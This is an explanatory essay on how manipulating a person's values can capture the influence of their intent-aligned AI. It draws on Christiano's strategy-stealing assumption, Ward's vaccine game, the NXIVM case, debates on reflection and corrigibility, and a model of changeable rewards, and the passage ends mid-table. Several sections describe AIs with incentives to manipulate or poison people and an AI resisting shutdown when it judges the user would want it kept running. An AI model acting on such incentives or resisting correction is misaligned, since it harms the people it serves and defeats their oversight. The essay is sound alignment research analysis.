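# How manipulating a person can capture the influence of that person's aligned AI

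## What do intent alignment and the strategy-stealing assumption promise?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims of the people they work for. Much of this research deals with AIs that might deceive or disobey those people. An AI that faithfully does whatever its user wants poses a less familiar problem. Anyone who can change what the user wants can redirect the AI, along with the money and power it manages, without touching its software. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this weakness in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on whether people with faithful AIs could compete with AIs that have their own goals. To understand the weakness, readers need the essay's larger argument, which combines a narrow definition of alignment with a claim about competition.

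### An AI that tries to do what its principal wants

Christiano's earlier essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is usually called intent alignment. H is the AI's principal, the person or group on whose behalf the AI acts and whose wishes define its task.

Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or know too little about the principal's tastes and still count as aligned, because alignment describes motives, not knowledge or ability. For example, an assistant who buys apples, unaware that the principal prefers oranges, has made a mistake while trying to get what the principal wants. An aligned AI would also try to learn the principal's preferences, and would ask about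 fruit when the choice matters enough to justify the interruption.

Suppose Ruth, who owns two bakeries, hands her business affairs to an AI, which invests her savings, bargains with her flour suppliers and negotiates her leases. If it misjudges the market one month and loses some of her money, it has managed badly but is still intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. An unaligned AI pursues goals of its own that no human principal gave it or would endorse. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano gave the stock example of an AI that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing. Such an AI could manage Ruth's accounts skillfully for as long as doing so served its own goal.

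The definition leaves open the meaning of "what H wants". Christiano concedes that this phrase is even more troublesome than "trying", and that working out its meaning is part of the alignment problem. He also separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from finding out which thing is right. Intent alignment therefore gives Ruth a capable AI that tries to do what she wants, but it doesn't ensure that her wishes are wise or that they will stay the same.

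### Ninety-nine groups against one

*The strategy-stealing assumption* opens with a thought experiment in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that, averaged over the ways events could go, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving purposes that humans like.

That hope needs an argument, because a faction with 1% of the wealth and a better plan than everyone else could in time own most of it. The humans also seem to be at a disadvantage. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained in a comment on Christiano's essay, an unaligned AI has one particular goal to pursue, whereas an aligned AI works for people who have not yet settled what they want. This might seem to mean that aligned AIs have to be better than their rivals just to keep up.

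Christiano takes his answer from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, and the unaligned AI holds the remaining 1%. If each human group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, by following the same kind of plan, then all 100 parties are in the same position and none can expect to end up with more than another. Their shares add up to the whole, so each party can expect 1%, and the humans together can expect 99%.

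Taylor proved a more general result. In her model, every player chooses an action, some unknown fact about the world also affects the outcome, and each player receives a share of a total. The game is "unit-sum", meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. It is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Taylor's theorem holds that, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is, if the coalition knows the other players' policy.

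The proof uses the earlier argument about groups. The majority forms k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and each group chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, these groups and the minority all expect equal shares. Any players left over receive zero or more, so the minority can expect at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest. When k is 100, the majority can expect at least 99%, the figure in the opening case.

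The proof doesn't require the majority to know the world better than the minority does, because the result holds for every value of the unknown fact. The majority also doesn't have to act as a single bloc, since each group chooses independently of the others. This matters because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

However, the theorem guarantees at most a proportionate share, and the guaranteed share rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the value.

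The more serious limits are in the argument's premises. It assumes that the total is fixed, but Lukas Finnveden observed in the discussion of Christiano's essay that in the real world a party can gain leverage by threatening to destroy value. It also assumes that the majority knows what it is copying. Taylor called this a major problem, because the right way to gain resources depends on a party's circumstances. For example, a plan that relies on having a harbour is no use to a party inland. She proposed treating each action in the model as a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources, but admitted that it is not obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour in those terms so that others could copy it.

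### What the assumption claims

The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence.

The word "stealing" misleads many readers. Game theorists use it for arguments in which one player adopts a strategy that the opponent could have used, without taking anything from them. Christiano explained to one commenter that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI would have used to find its strategy, so it doesn't have to watch its rival and copy the moves. If careful study of the property market would lead a paperclip-maximizing AI to buy warehouses, the same study would lead Ruth's AI to buy warehouses too. This presupposes that her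 AI is as capable as the other one, so the assumption applies only where people have learned to build AIs that are both aligned and competitive.

Flexible influence is money, power or any other means whose use people can decide later. Ruth's savings are flexible, but a legacy that she has irrevocably tied to the upkeep of a clock tower is not, however large. The paperclip AI doesn't need flexibility, because its goal already determines what it will do with the universe. Humans, as Christiano says, do not yet know what they want in the long run. If they had to choose a final goal before they could compete, they would either choose badly or fall behind while they thought about it. The strategy-stealing assumption offers a way out of this dilemma, because most ambitious plans begin by gathering things that are useful for almost any purpose, and people can do that before they decide on a purpose.

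The principal would therefore give such an AI broad instructions. Christiano's example is "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than an order to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. The AI gets its principal into a strong position and later asks what the principal wants to use it for. This almost eliminates the human handicap that Shah described, but it makes a great deal depend on the principal's eventual answer.

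Copying works best for plans of this resource-gathering kind. Christiano writes that an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Plans that spread influence among allies are harder to copy. If a group gains influence by preferring to work with people who share its values, another group can do the same only if its own values are at least as common. Manoeuvres that exploit a peculiarity of an institution, such as an obscure parliamentary rule that happens to favour one set of values, are harder still to copy, and Christiano is unsure whether the other side can match them at all.

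Another of his reasons for thinking that the long run resembles a contest over fixed shares is that what is physically achievable depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more resources, but human decisions change the date by decades, while astronomical events unfold over billions of years. So unless people cause extinction, their actions now mainly change how much weight different preferences carry.

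### How far to trust it

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and says there is no clean argument for it. He regards it as a good enough approximation to act on, and as a default from which to look for exceptions. He lists eleven ways it could fail, two of which concern persuasion. Somebody may change what an aligned AI's principal wants, and some values may be easier to talk people into than others.

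The default is attractive because it lowers the standard that alignment research has to meet. Researchers only have to build an AI that keeps its principals competitive while they work out what is good for humanity, and the AI doesn't need to know the answer itself. Christiano adds that a large majority has options besides copying a minority's strategy, since it can often stop the minority from doing harm.

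Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated alignment with Christiano at length, pointed out in the comments that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim is that humans can match an unaligned AI's gains in flexible influence. The stronger claim is that the world turns out acceptably if they do, which depends on how they use that influence. The difference matters here because manipulation can make the stronger claim false even when the narrow one is true.

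Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share, but he was a little puzzled about how the world would reach that state. In the scenarios that usually worried him, people fail to solve alignment, deploy the AIs anyway, and lose most of the resources to them. He thought the 99-to-1 division was more likely if AI advanced gradually, many systems existed, and somebody built a few unaligned ones by accident or out of malice.

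In a small poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and only four went above 50%. The respondents selected themselves, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion at large, but most of them doubted the assumption even though they belonged to the community where it developed. The assumption is best read as a statement of what would have to be true for aligned AI to protect human influence, and each proposed failure as a reason it might not be true.

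### Beliefs, values and threats

Whether persuasion is such a failure depends on what the persuader changes. If a property company wanted the corner site where one of Ruth's bakeries stands, it might tell her, truly or falsely, that the street is about to close to traffic and that her trade will collapse. If she sells for that reason, the company has changed her beliefs about how to get a secure income, but she still wants one. The company might instead coerce her by threatening a lawsuit she cannot afford to fight, so that she gives up the site while wishing she could keep it. Or the company's agents might change her values by befriending her and working on her for months, until she no longer cares about the bakeries and wants the company's scheme for the district to succeed for its own sake.

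These cases overlap in practice, partly because people want most things as a means to something else, and new information alone can make them give up a means. Strictly speaking, a change of values is a change in what a person wants for its own sake.

Manipulation can work on beliefs or values, and philosophers have found it hard to define. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) describes it as pervasive in human life yet poorly understood. Noggle's *Manipulation in politics* (2021) treats it as a form of power, a way to get people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and stresses that it is difficult to distinguish from persuasion, coercion and physical force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most existing theories by whether they see manipulation as trickery, as pressure or as bypassing a person's reason, and reports no agreement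 among them.

The encyclopedia's everyday examples include charm, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgement, all aimed at a single choice. It distinguishes these from the "global" manipulation discussed in debates about free will, in which someone reprograms most or all of a person's mind. Capturing the influence of a person's AI requires manipulation between these two, which changes the person's goals beyond a single decision but may leave the rest of their mind mostly unchanged.

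As a working definition, manipulation is deliberately changing what a person believes or wants, for the manipulator's own benefit, by means other than honest reasons or threats. The manipulator may be a human or an AI. This definition is neutral among the theories but somewhat vague about where manipulation begins.

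## How does changing a person's values hand over that person's AI?

The goal of an intent-aligned AI refers to a person. Ruth's AI tries to do whatever Ruth wants at the time, so changing what she wants changes what the AI tries to do. Changing Ruth's values doesn't change the paperclip AI's goal, because nothing that happens to her changes what a paperclip is.

Suppose the property company's agents win Ruth over to its scheme for the district without tampering with her AI. When the AI next reviews her affairs, it notices that she talks about them differently, asks her what she wants, and gets a clear and sincere answer. It then acts on her new wishes, as a good assistant would. It sells the corner site to the company, moves her savings into the scheme, and works on the planning application instead of the price of flour. An engineer who inspected the AI would find no fault, because it was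 trying to do what Ruth wanted at every step.

Let u(t) be Ruth's ranking of possible outcomes at time t. Her AI always chooses the action with the best expected outcome according to u(t). An outsider who wants the AI to act differently can break into it and change this rule, or manipulate Ruth and change u(t). If u(t) changes, the AI will choose different actions even though its rule is the same.

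Christiano calls this weakness "persuasion as fragility". In his example, an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" will serve a different end as soon as somebody changes what Paul wants. This threatens his hope that intent-aligned AIs could handle competition while their principals think in peace about what they value. If rivals can win by changing what the principals value, that thinking is no longer protected from the competition.

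Ruth has good reason to want an AI that adapts when her wishes change. If she had nursed a sick sister for a year and then decided to give the bakeries to her staff, she would expect her AI to arrange it rather than hold her to last year's wishes. But the AI may be unable to distinguish this change from the one the company produced, because in both cases Ruth sincerely wants something new. Some designs would adapt less readily, but an AI that simply does what its principal currently wants will follow either change.

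Under the strategy-stealing argument, people should keep their influence flexible, which makes them more exposed to this kind of manipulation. If Ruth becomes devoted to the company's scheme, her savings can go into it the same afternoon, but the company can't use a legacy tied to a clock tower.

### What the manipulator gains

Ruth's present resources are the most obvious gain, but often not the largest. Suppose she has $1 million in savings and earns $150,000 a year from the bakeries. A thief who emptied her accounts would get $1 million, while a company that captured her would get the use of that money and her later earnings, a total of $2.5 million over ten years even if she invested none of it. She would also keep working, because she would have a cause to earn money for.

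The company also gains the labour of Ruth's AI. The AI now serves the scheme with the skill it once applied to suppliers and landlords, and with everything it has learned about her neighbours and their finances. Its work could include persuading other shopkeepers on the street. If AIs come to do most valuable work, this labour could be worth more than the savings.

Finally, the AI begins to defend the new values. Before the change, it might have warned Ruth that her new friends worked for a developer. Afterwards, Ruth considers the scheme one of the best things in her life and doesn't want anyone to talk her out of it. If her brother tries, she may ask the AI to prepare answers to his arguments or block his messages, and an AI that does what she wants will help. Her brother therefore faces an obstacle the company didn't, unless the AI was already guarding her against persuasion when the company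 began.

Anyone who would benefit from such a change has a reason to bring it about. Wei Dai described this incentive in 2018, the year before Christiano published *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Dai argued that in a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some aligned with other owners or users, people would have a strong incentive to use their own AIs to manipulate other people's values to their own benefit. The manipulator can therefore be an ordinary competitor whose AI is as faithful to him as Ruth's is to her, and not only an unaligned AI.

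Dai added that the incentive remains even if other people lose more than the manipulator gains. Suppose the company spends $100,000 on winning Ruth over and gets only $500,000 of benefit from her, and she neglects her bakeries until they close. By her old values, Ruth has lost far more than the company gained. But the company is still $400,000 better off, so it has no financial reason to hold back.

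### Capturing a rival or destroying one

A party that wants a larger share of the world's influence would usually prefer to capture its rivals rather than ruin them, because it gains more that way. Suppose ten parties each hold 10%. If one destroys a rival along with everything the rival owns, the nine remaining parties each hold a ninth of what is left, or 11.1%. The attacker gains 1.1 percentage points, but so does each of the eight bystanders, although only the attacker spent resources on the attack. If the attacker captures the rival instead, it directs 20% and the bystanders stay at 10% each.

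With n equal parties, destroying one rival raises the attacker's share from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), a gain of 1/(n(n − 1)). Capturing one rival raises it to 2/n, a gain of 1/n. The gain from capture is n − 1 times as large, or nine times among ten parties and 99 times among a hundred. The gains are equal only when there are two parties, because either method then leaves the attacker with everything.

Capturing part of a rival's influence can benefit an attacker more than destroying the rival entirely. Among ten parties, slightly more than a ninth of one rival's influence is enough. A manipulator could therefore leave Ruth attached to her bakeries and her family, as long as she also developed a modest devotion to the scheme.

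The comparison assumes that parties care about their share of resources, as they would if they were competing over a fixed total in the long run. A party that only wanted more resources for itself would gain nothing from destroying someone else's, so the case for capture would be even stronger. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of each method. Capturing a determined rival might be far harder than ruining one, and a ninefold larger gain would not help an attacker who had no idea how to capture the rival.

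### The vaccine game

These sums treat influence as a single quantity that passes from one holder to another. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) models how the incentive to manipulate people arises when AIs have to learn their goals from them.

Francis Rhys Ward, an AI researcher, starts from reward learning, in which an AI infers its goal from human feedback because goals are hard to specify precisely for most real tasks. Ward uses a version called an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI has to work this out from what the human does, so its best action depends on her behaviour. Ward calls this dependence a response incentive. It makes the AI useful to the human, but it also makes her worth attacking, because anyone who controls her behaviour influences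 what her AI learns to pursue.

Ward imagines a pandemic with two possible types of vaccine. Two humans, each paired with an AI, disagree about how much of each type to make. Each human can state which type she prefers, and her AI produces vaccine accordingly. All the players can observe one another's actions. One of the AIs can also poison the human in the other pair, who then gives her own AI no feedback. Ward concludes that the first AI has an incentive to do this, because the poisoning changes what the second AI learns and therefore which vaccine it makes.

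He calls this a manipulation incentive and defines it as a kind of incentive to influence something. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to influence something if that thing would have turned out differently had the agent not played its best strategy, however well the other players responded. The incentive is manipulative when the agent influences another player's action and leaves that player worse off. The definition includes side effects, so an AI can have a manipulation incentive without being hostile to its target. Ward's game is a worked example rather than an experiment, so it shows that the incentive can exist between AIs that each serve a human, but not how strong or common it would be. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) published a three-page version of the work, including a proposed remedy, at a conference on multi-agent systems.

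The poisoned woman still wants the same vaccine as before, but her AI can't find out which one it is. Poisoning her isn't manipulation under the working definition given earlier, since it changes neither her beliefs nor her values. A manipulator who changed her values could do better than the poisoner, because she would then sincerely tell her AI to make the manipulator's vaccine.

Ward gives no quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative additions. In this example, each AI makes 100 doses. The manipulator wants as much of type 1 as possible, and the target wants type 2. If the target tells her AI nothing, it makes equal amounts of both.

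| What happens to the target | Type 1 doses | Type 2 doses | Manipulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| She falls silent | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| She comes to want type 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Converting the target gains the manipulator twice as much as silencing her, because her AI has to guess what she wants if she is silent but gets clear directions from her if she is converted. Even if silencing her took fewer resources, the manipulator would still prefer conversion as long as the extra resources it required were worth less than 50 doses.

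The manipulator's gain depends on the capacity of the target's AI, not the manipulator's own. If her AI could make 1,000 doses, silencing her would gain the manipulator 500 and converting her would gain 1,000, even though the manipulator's own AI made only 100. Giving the target a more powerful AI would make her a more attractive victim. A weak party that was unusually good at persuasion and had a strong neighbour would have the most to gain.

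The assumption about silence also matters. A cautious AI might stop working when its human stopped answering, and the manipulator would then gain no type 1 doses by poisoning her. Designers can therefore remove much of the reward for silencing people by choosing what an AI does without instructions. This precaution doesn't help against conversion, because a converted person still gives the AI clear instructions.

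Ward's definition of manipulation requires the target to end up worse off, which is ambiguous when conversion changes her preferences. The converted woman has lost all 100 of the doses she originally wanted, but the 200 she has now fully satisfy her new preferences. If the new preferences set the standard, the most successful manipulation would not count as manipulation, so the definition has to measure her loss by the preferences she had before anyone interfered with them.

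### Clare Bronfman and NXIVM

Rich people have long employed agents who carry out their wishes, and Dai has suggested that cults may be examples of people exploiting weaknesses in how others judge what is worthwhile. American court records describe how one group, NXIVM, obtained the use of an heiress's money and hired help. Clare Bronfman, an heir to the Seagram drinks fortune, sat on its executive board from at least 2009 until 2018. Keith Raniere founded NXIVM, which presented itself as an executive coaching and self-help organization. In 2019 a jury convicted him of crimes including racketeering, sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *NXIVM Executive Board Member Clare Bronfman Sentenced to 81 Months in Prison* (2020). Bronfman pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, which concerned harbouring an immigrant for financial gain and misusing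 a dead associate's financial accounts.

Garaufis (2020), the judge who sentenced her, described in *Sentencing Memorandum* how her wealth had served Raniere. She gave more than $100 million to NXIVM and his other ventures. She paid more than $400,000 to a Canadian company to spy on people he considered enemies. After his arrest, she put $13.8 million into a trust to pay the legal fees of Raniere and her other co-defendants. The trust was irrevocable, so the money would have stayed committed even if she had later turned against him.

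Bronfman also got other people to work for Raniere. In September 2017 he emailed her a draft letter threatening a woman who had left DOS, a secret society he ran within NXIVM. Bronfman sent the text to an associate in Mexico less than half an hour later, and the next day the woman received it, almost word for word, from a Mexican lawyer. Bronfman had also used her family connections for Raniere. In 2008 she pressed a friend of her father's to help bring criminal charges against a prominent critic of NXIVM. After her father called the group a cult in *Forbes* magazine, she infected his computer with software that let another member read his email, mostly at Raniere's request.

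The investigators in Canada invoiced Bronfman as their customer and did the work she was paying for, so they did not need to be loyal to Raniere. An AI that managed her fortune and did whatever she wanted would have been in a similar position. Her conduct towards her father and the group's critics also resembles the defence of new values described above, since she used her resources against people who might have weakened the group's influence over its members.

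Garaufis found that she had shown Raniere allegiance "whatever the cost, whomever it hurt", and that she seemed to have a pattern of wilful blindness about what he did. Garaufis did not find that she knew about DOS before June 2017 or that she knowingly funded a sex cult, and he made no finding about how her loyalty arose. He wrote that her belief that Raniere had changed her life for the better was "beside the point", because he was sentencing her for what she had done. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the sentence in *United States v. Raniere* (2022) and observed that the judge had mainly been concerned with her conduct after she learned of DOS.

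In *Sentencing Memorandum of Clare Bronfman*, her lawyers Sullivan and Levin (2020) wrote that she felt "devoid of purpose" when she came to her first classes and had already seen the organization help members of her family. They said she paid for something she deeply believed in, and that unscrupulous people took advantage of her trust. They were writing to obtain a lighter sentence. They also describe a change in her beliefs more than in her values, since in their account she had always wanted to do good and was wrong about whether NXIVM did any.

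In 2020, when Raniere's convictions were public, she still told the judge that he had greatly changed her life for the better, and Garaufis noted that she continued to stand by him. If she had supported Raniere only because of a factual mistake, the evidence at his trial should have ended her support. Her continued support looks more like loyalty for its own sake, although people also hold on to mistaken beliefs despite strong evidence. The record therefore supports the later part of the mechanism, in which whoever gains a wealthy person's allegiance also gains the use of her money and hired agents. It is much weaker evidence that Raniere deliberately gave her new values.

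Human agents are also less dependable than the AI in the argument. The family friend whom Bronfman asked for help later testified at Raniere's trial, as did a senior NXIVM member who had worked alongside Bronfman. People who carry out a manipulated person's wishes can refuse, resign or talk to the police. Whether an AI would do any of these things depends on how its developers design it.

### Why a more secure AI leaves the person exposed

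Most ways of taking Ruth's money leave her AI on her side. If a thief empties her account, she still wants what she wanted before, and the AI will trace the money, try to recover it and protect the rest. If someone threatens her, she may give in, but her AI can look for a way to escape the threat and resume its old plans once the threat has passed. If the company lies to her about the street closing to traffic, the AI can use the council's plans to show her that this is false, which gives her a reason to keep the site.

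Once the company has changed Ruth's values, her AI has no stolen money to recover and may have no falsehood to correct. She is giving her money away willingly and would regard any attempt to get it back as interference with her life. A perfect theft would give the company as much of her present wealth as a perfect capture, but it would leave her angry and in possession of a capable AI, rather than allied with the company.

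An attacker might instead tamper with the AI itself, for example by altering its instructions or corrupting its training. This turns the AI against Ruth, but it also makes the AI's actions differ from what she wants. She may notice that it is buying things she never asked for. An auditor can test for such discrepancies, and engineers can replace the AI with an earlier copy. Capture creates no such discrepancy, because Ruth approves of what her AI is doing. The AI would pass any test that compared its actions with her present wishes, and an earlier copy would ask her what she wanted and then pursue the same goals.

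Security measures for the AI therefore don't stop an attacker from changing Ruth's values. A sensible attacker will choose the cheaper method, so her fortune is only as secure as the weaker of the two defences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that breaking into her AI would cost the company $50,000 and changing her values would cost $300,000. The company will attack the AI. If better engineering then raises the cost of a break-in to $10 million, the company will try to change Ruth's values instead. The engineering has made her AI 200 times as expensive to break into, but her fortune only six times as expensive to capture.

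Progress in alignment can also increase what a manipulator gains by changing someone's values. Few people would let an AI run their affairs if strangers could hijack it or it might pursue its own goals. Once AIs become trustworthy in these respects, people have good reason to delegate more to them, and the AIs then direct more wealth and labour according to each person's wishes. But the people themselves may be no harder to influence than before.

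Protecting people's AIs doesn't make the people themselves harder to influence, though they may not be easy to influence in the first place. Dai suspects that they are quite vulnerable. He compares human values to machine-learning systems, which can perform well on familiar inputs but fail badly on unfamiliar ones or on inputs designed to fool them. People may likewise make sensible judgements only within a limited range of situations, and a clever enough opponent could search for arguments or experiences outside that range. Another researcher replied that the comparison is weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly about their reactions and should be able to notice attempts to trick them. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that this may often be enough against human manipulators, but he doubted that it would be enough against much more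 powerful attempts.

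## Which kinds of aligned AI would follow the changed values?

"What the principal wants" can mean the orders the principal gives, the aims he has at the moment, or the aims he would settle on after more thought. Ordinarily these mostly agree, so an AI that serves one will serve the others well enough. After manipulation they differ, and how much the manipulator gains depends on which one the AI serves.

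Suppose Henrik has an AI that manages his $10 million charitable fund and spends it on bed nets against malaria. On day 10, the director of a political institute, who wants the money, wins Henrik over with flattery and a sense of belonging. By that evening, Henrik cares about the institute's success for its own sake. On day 11, a $100,000 payment for nets is due.

### Where the money goes on day 11

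An AI that obeys instructions will pay for the nets unless Henrik tells it not to. If he tells it to send the $100,000 to the institute, it will do that, but it will keep spending the rest of the fund on nets until he gives another order. The director therefore gains only as much as Henrik thinks to ask for. But the director may not need to change Henrik's values at all, since this AI would also carry out an order that Henrik gave under pressure and later regretted.

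An AI that serves current preferences is the most literal reading of Christiano's definition. It is harder to trick in that way, because it can notice that an order doesn't match what Henrik cares about and ask him about it. But if the director really converts Henrik, the AI takes up the new cause without waiting for orders, as Ruth's does, so the director gets the use of the whole $10 million and not just the $100,000.

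An AI required to behave as its user expects would also follow the changed values. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a paper on generative AI and people's sense of self, discusses a standard under which users should be able to recognize an assistant's actions as things they would or could have done themselves. On day 11, Henrik would recognize a gift to the institute as something he would do, while the payment for nets would surprise him. The paper leaves open whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate.

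The other two designs serve something other than what Henrik wants today. One serves his preferences on reflection, which are those he would have after thinking the matter through with enough time, accurate information and the best arguments on both sides. The other serves an idealized Henrik, who may be unlike anyone he could become. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, trace this idea to two sources. One is a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to go by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The other is the philosophers' "ideal observer", who is fully informed, impartial and calm.

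Either design could refuse to fund the institute even though Henrik sincerely wants to. Whether it does depends on which Henrik the reflection starts from. (A designer could also have the AI keep serving his preferences of day 9, which would save the nets but would bind him to them if he later changed his mind for good reasons.)

### Starting from day 9 or from day 11

If the reflection starts from Henrik as he is on day 11, it will undo some kinds of influence. If the director had only told him that bed nets no longer work, he would return to supporting malaria work once he had accurate information. A passing enthusiasm might fade in a quiet week. But Henrik now values the institute for its own sake, and thinking more clearly may mostly help him find better ways to serve it. Idealization can even make matters worse. If he is a little ashamed of his remaining attachment to the nets, he wishes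 he were a more devoted supporter of the institute, and the AI will serve that idealized version of him.

If the reflection starts from the Henrik of day 9, the AI has to work out what he would have concluded if he had heard the director's case with time to check it and somebody to argue the other side. The answer may not be nets, because this Henrik would also switch if the institute has a good case. The director can therefore still gain whatever honest argument would have won him, but not the extra gain from flattery.

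One objection is that the earlier Henrik hasn't lived through day 10, and people learn things from experience that no description conveys. In a discussion of idealized judgement, one of Dai's correspondents gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation method but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. The correspondent would often trust people in a situation over idealized people who reason about it from afar. Christiano replied that an idealized person could choose to have any experience he thought would improve his views. Henrik's reflection could then include a visit to the institute, but somebody would still have to separate what he learned on day 10 from the flattery.

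If an AI idealizes a person's values thoroughly enough, the values it starts from might not matter. If a perfectly informed and impartial Henrik would send the money to the same place whether or not the director had converted him, the director would gain nothing by converting him. Nobody has shown that he would. And if every donor's idealized self agreed about where the money should go, Henrik's AI would be serving an ethical theory rather than Henrik in particular.

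To start from day 9, the AI also has to know what Henrik was like then and have a reason to go back to that day. If he acquired the AI on day 12, or if the director had been manipulating him for two years, there may be no record of a suitable earlier self. Even with a good record, the AI would face the separate problem of detecting that something had gone wrong on day 10.

### Would such an AI still accept correction?

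An AI that reasons from Henrik's values on day 9 may have to disobey the orders he gives it now. In the comments under Christiano's 2019 essay, Dai, Christiano and Issa Rice argued about what follows when an AI doesn't defer to its user's present wishes. They called an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

Dai's first concern was competition. He wrote that users make all kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the goals and plans for them directly, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. Giving in to the director would be one such mistake if Henrik's true goals are those of day 9. Dai later compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may know that the opponent is gaining a better position and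 still be unable to respond, except by handing every move to his own AI that plays to win.

Christiano said he had broader wishes in mind, such as acquiring flexible influence. In earlier writings he had described AIs that learn narrow aims, such as the wish to schedule an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected him of equivocating, and thought he relied on narrow preferences to argue that his AIs would be safe and on broad ones to argue that they would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow learners were for a step in training, and that corrigibility concerns a person's short-term "preferences-on-reflection". He argued that a wish to stay in control makes sense only if it is understood this way, because a person often can't tell whether he is in control. An AI that tries to keep him in control therefore has to go by what he would judge if he understood the situation.

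This reply answers part of Dai's objection, because an AI of this kind needn't repeat mistakes that its user would reject on reflection. But Rice pointed out that an AI that follows what its user would think on reflection is likely to make the present user unhappy, and Dai shared this doubt. Reflection is meant to change people's minds, so the user will disagree now with many of the conclusions they would reach later. Henrik, for example, would be furious on day 11 to learn that his AI had bought more nets.

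A further comment in the exchange was that Christiano's AI would resist its user's attempts to turn it off if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. The original definition of corrigibility, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires an AI to cooperate when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepted that serving preferences on reflection differs from being corrigible. He expected a well-calibrated AI to be right on average when it resisted correction, but added that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for robustness.

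Being right on average is poor protection against a manipulator, who will look for the people and arguments that the AI misjudges. But enforced corrigibility brings back the vulnerability that reflection was meant to remove. If Henrik on day 11 can always switch his AI off or have it altered, the director only has to persuade him to replace it with one that obeys instructions.

Christiano also had no strong view about whether the AI should answer to the user or to something like a hypothetical, more secure version of the user, although in Henrik's case that choice could decide who gets the money. He conceded that any particular process of reflection might fail to capture what a person actually prefers. One commenter warned that the AI might misread the user's state of mind and begin reflecting from the wrong starting point.

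Dai's argument has a gap too. The AI that wins in his comparison correctly understands its user's goals, but he didn't explain how anyone would build it or discover that it had got the goals wrong. Christiano thought that estimating a person's values and then optimizing the estimate was much worse than doing what the person wants and asking them later if necessary. But if the AI asked Henrik later, he would already have been manipulated.

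### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues ask whether a precise rule could settle such cases. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the AI takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function R scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

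Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers his preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how he judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's action can influence the next θ as well as the next state of the world:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

A person whose reward function changes may score the same step differently at different times, so the total score is undefined until someone decides which scores to add up. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

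In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30. Showing him a conspiracy theory at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the AI uses Bob's current scores at each step, and −300 if it uses his original scores. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's current scores will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

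The paper compares eight rules for choosing the scores. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, applies the rules to Henrik. It takes day 9 as the start and assumes the AI doesn't try to change him back.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Main cost | Day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making him easier to satisfy | Institute |
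| Final reward | The person he ends up as | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced | Institute, if the conversion lasts |
| Initial reward | The person he was at the start | Can lock in his starting preferences | Nets |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have been at each moment without the AI | AI can't help him improve on that course | Institute |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave his development unaltered | May allow the AI to do little or nothing | Institute |
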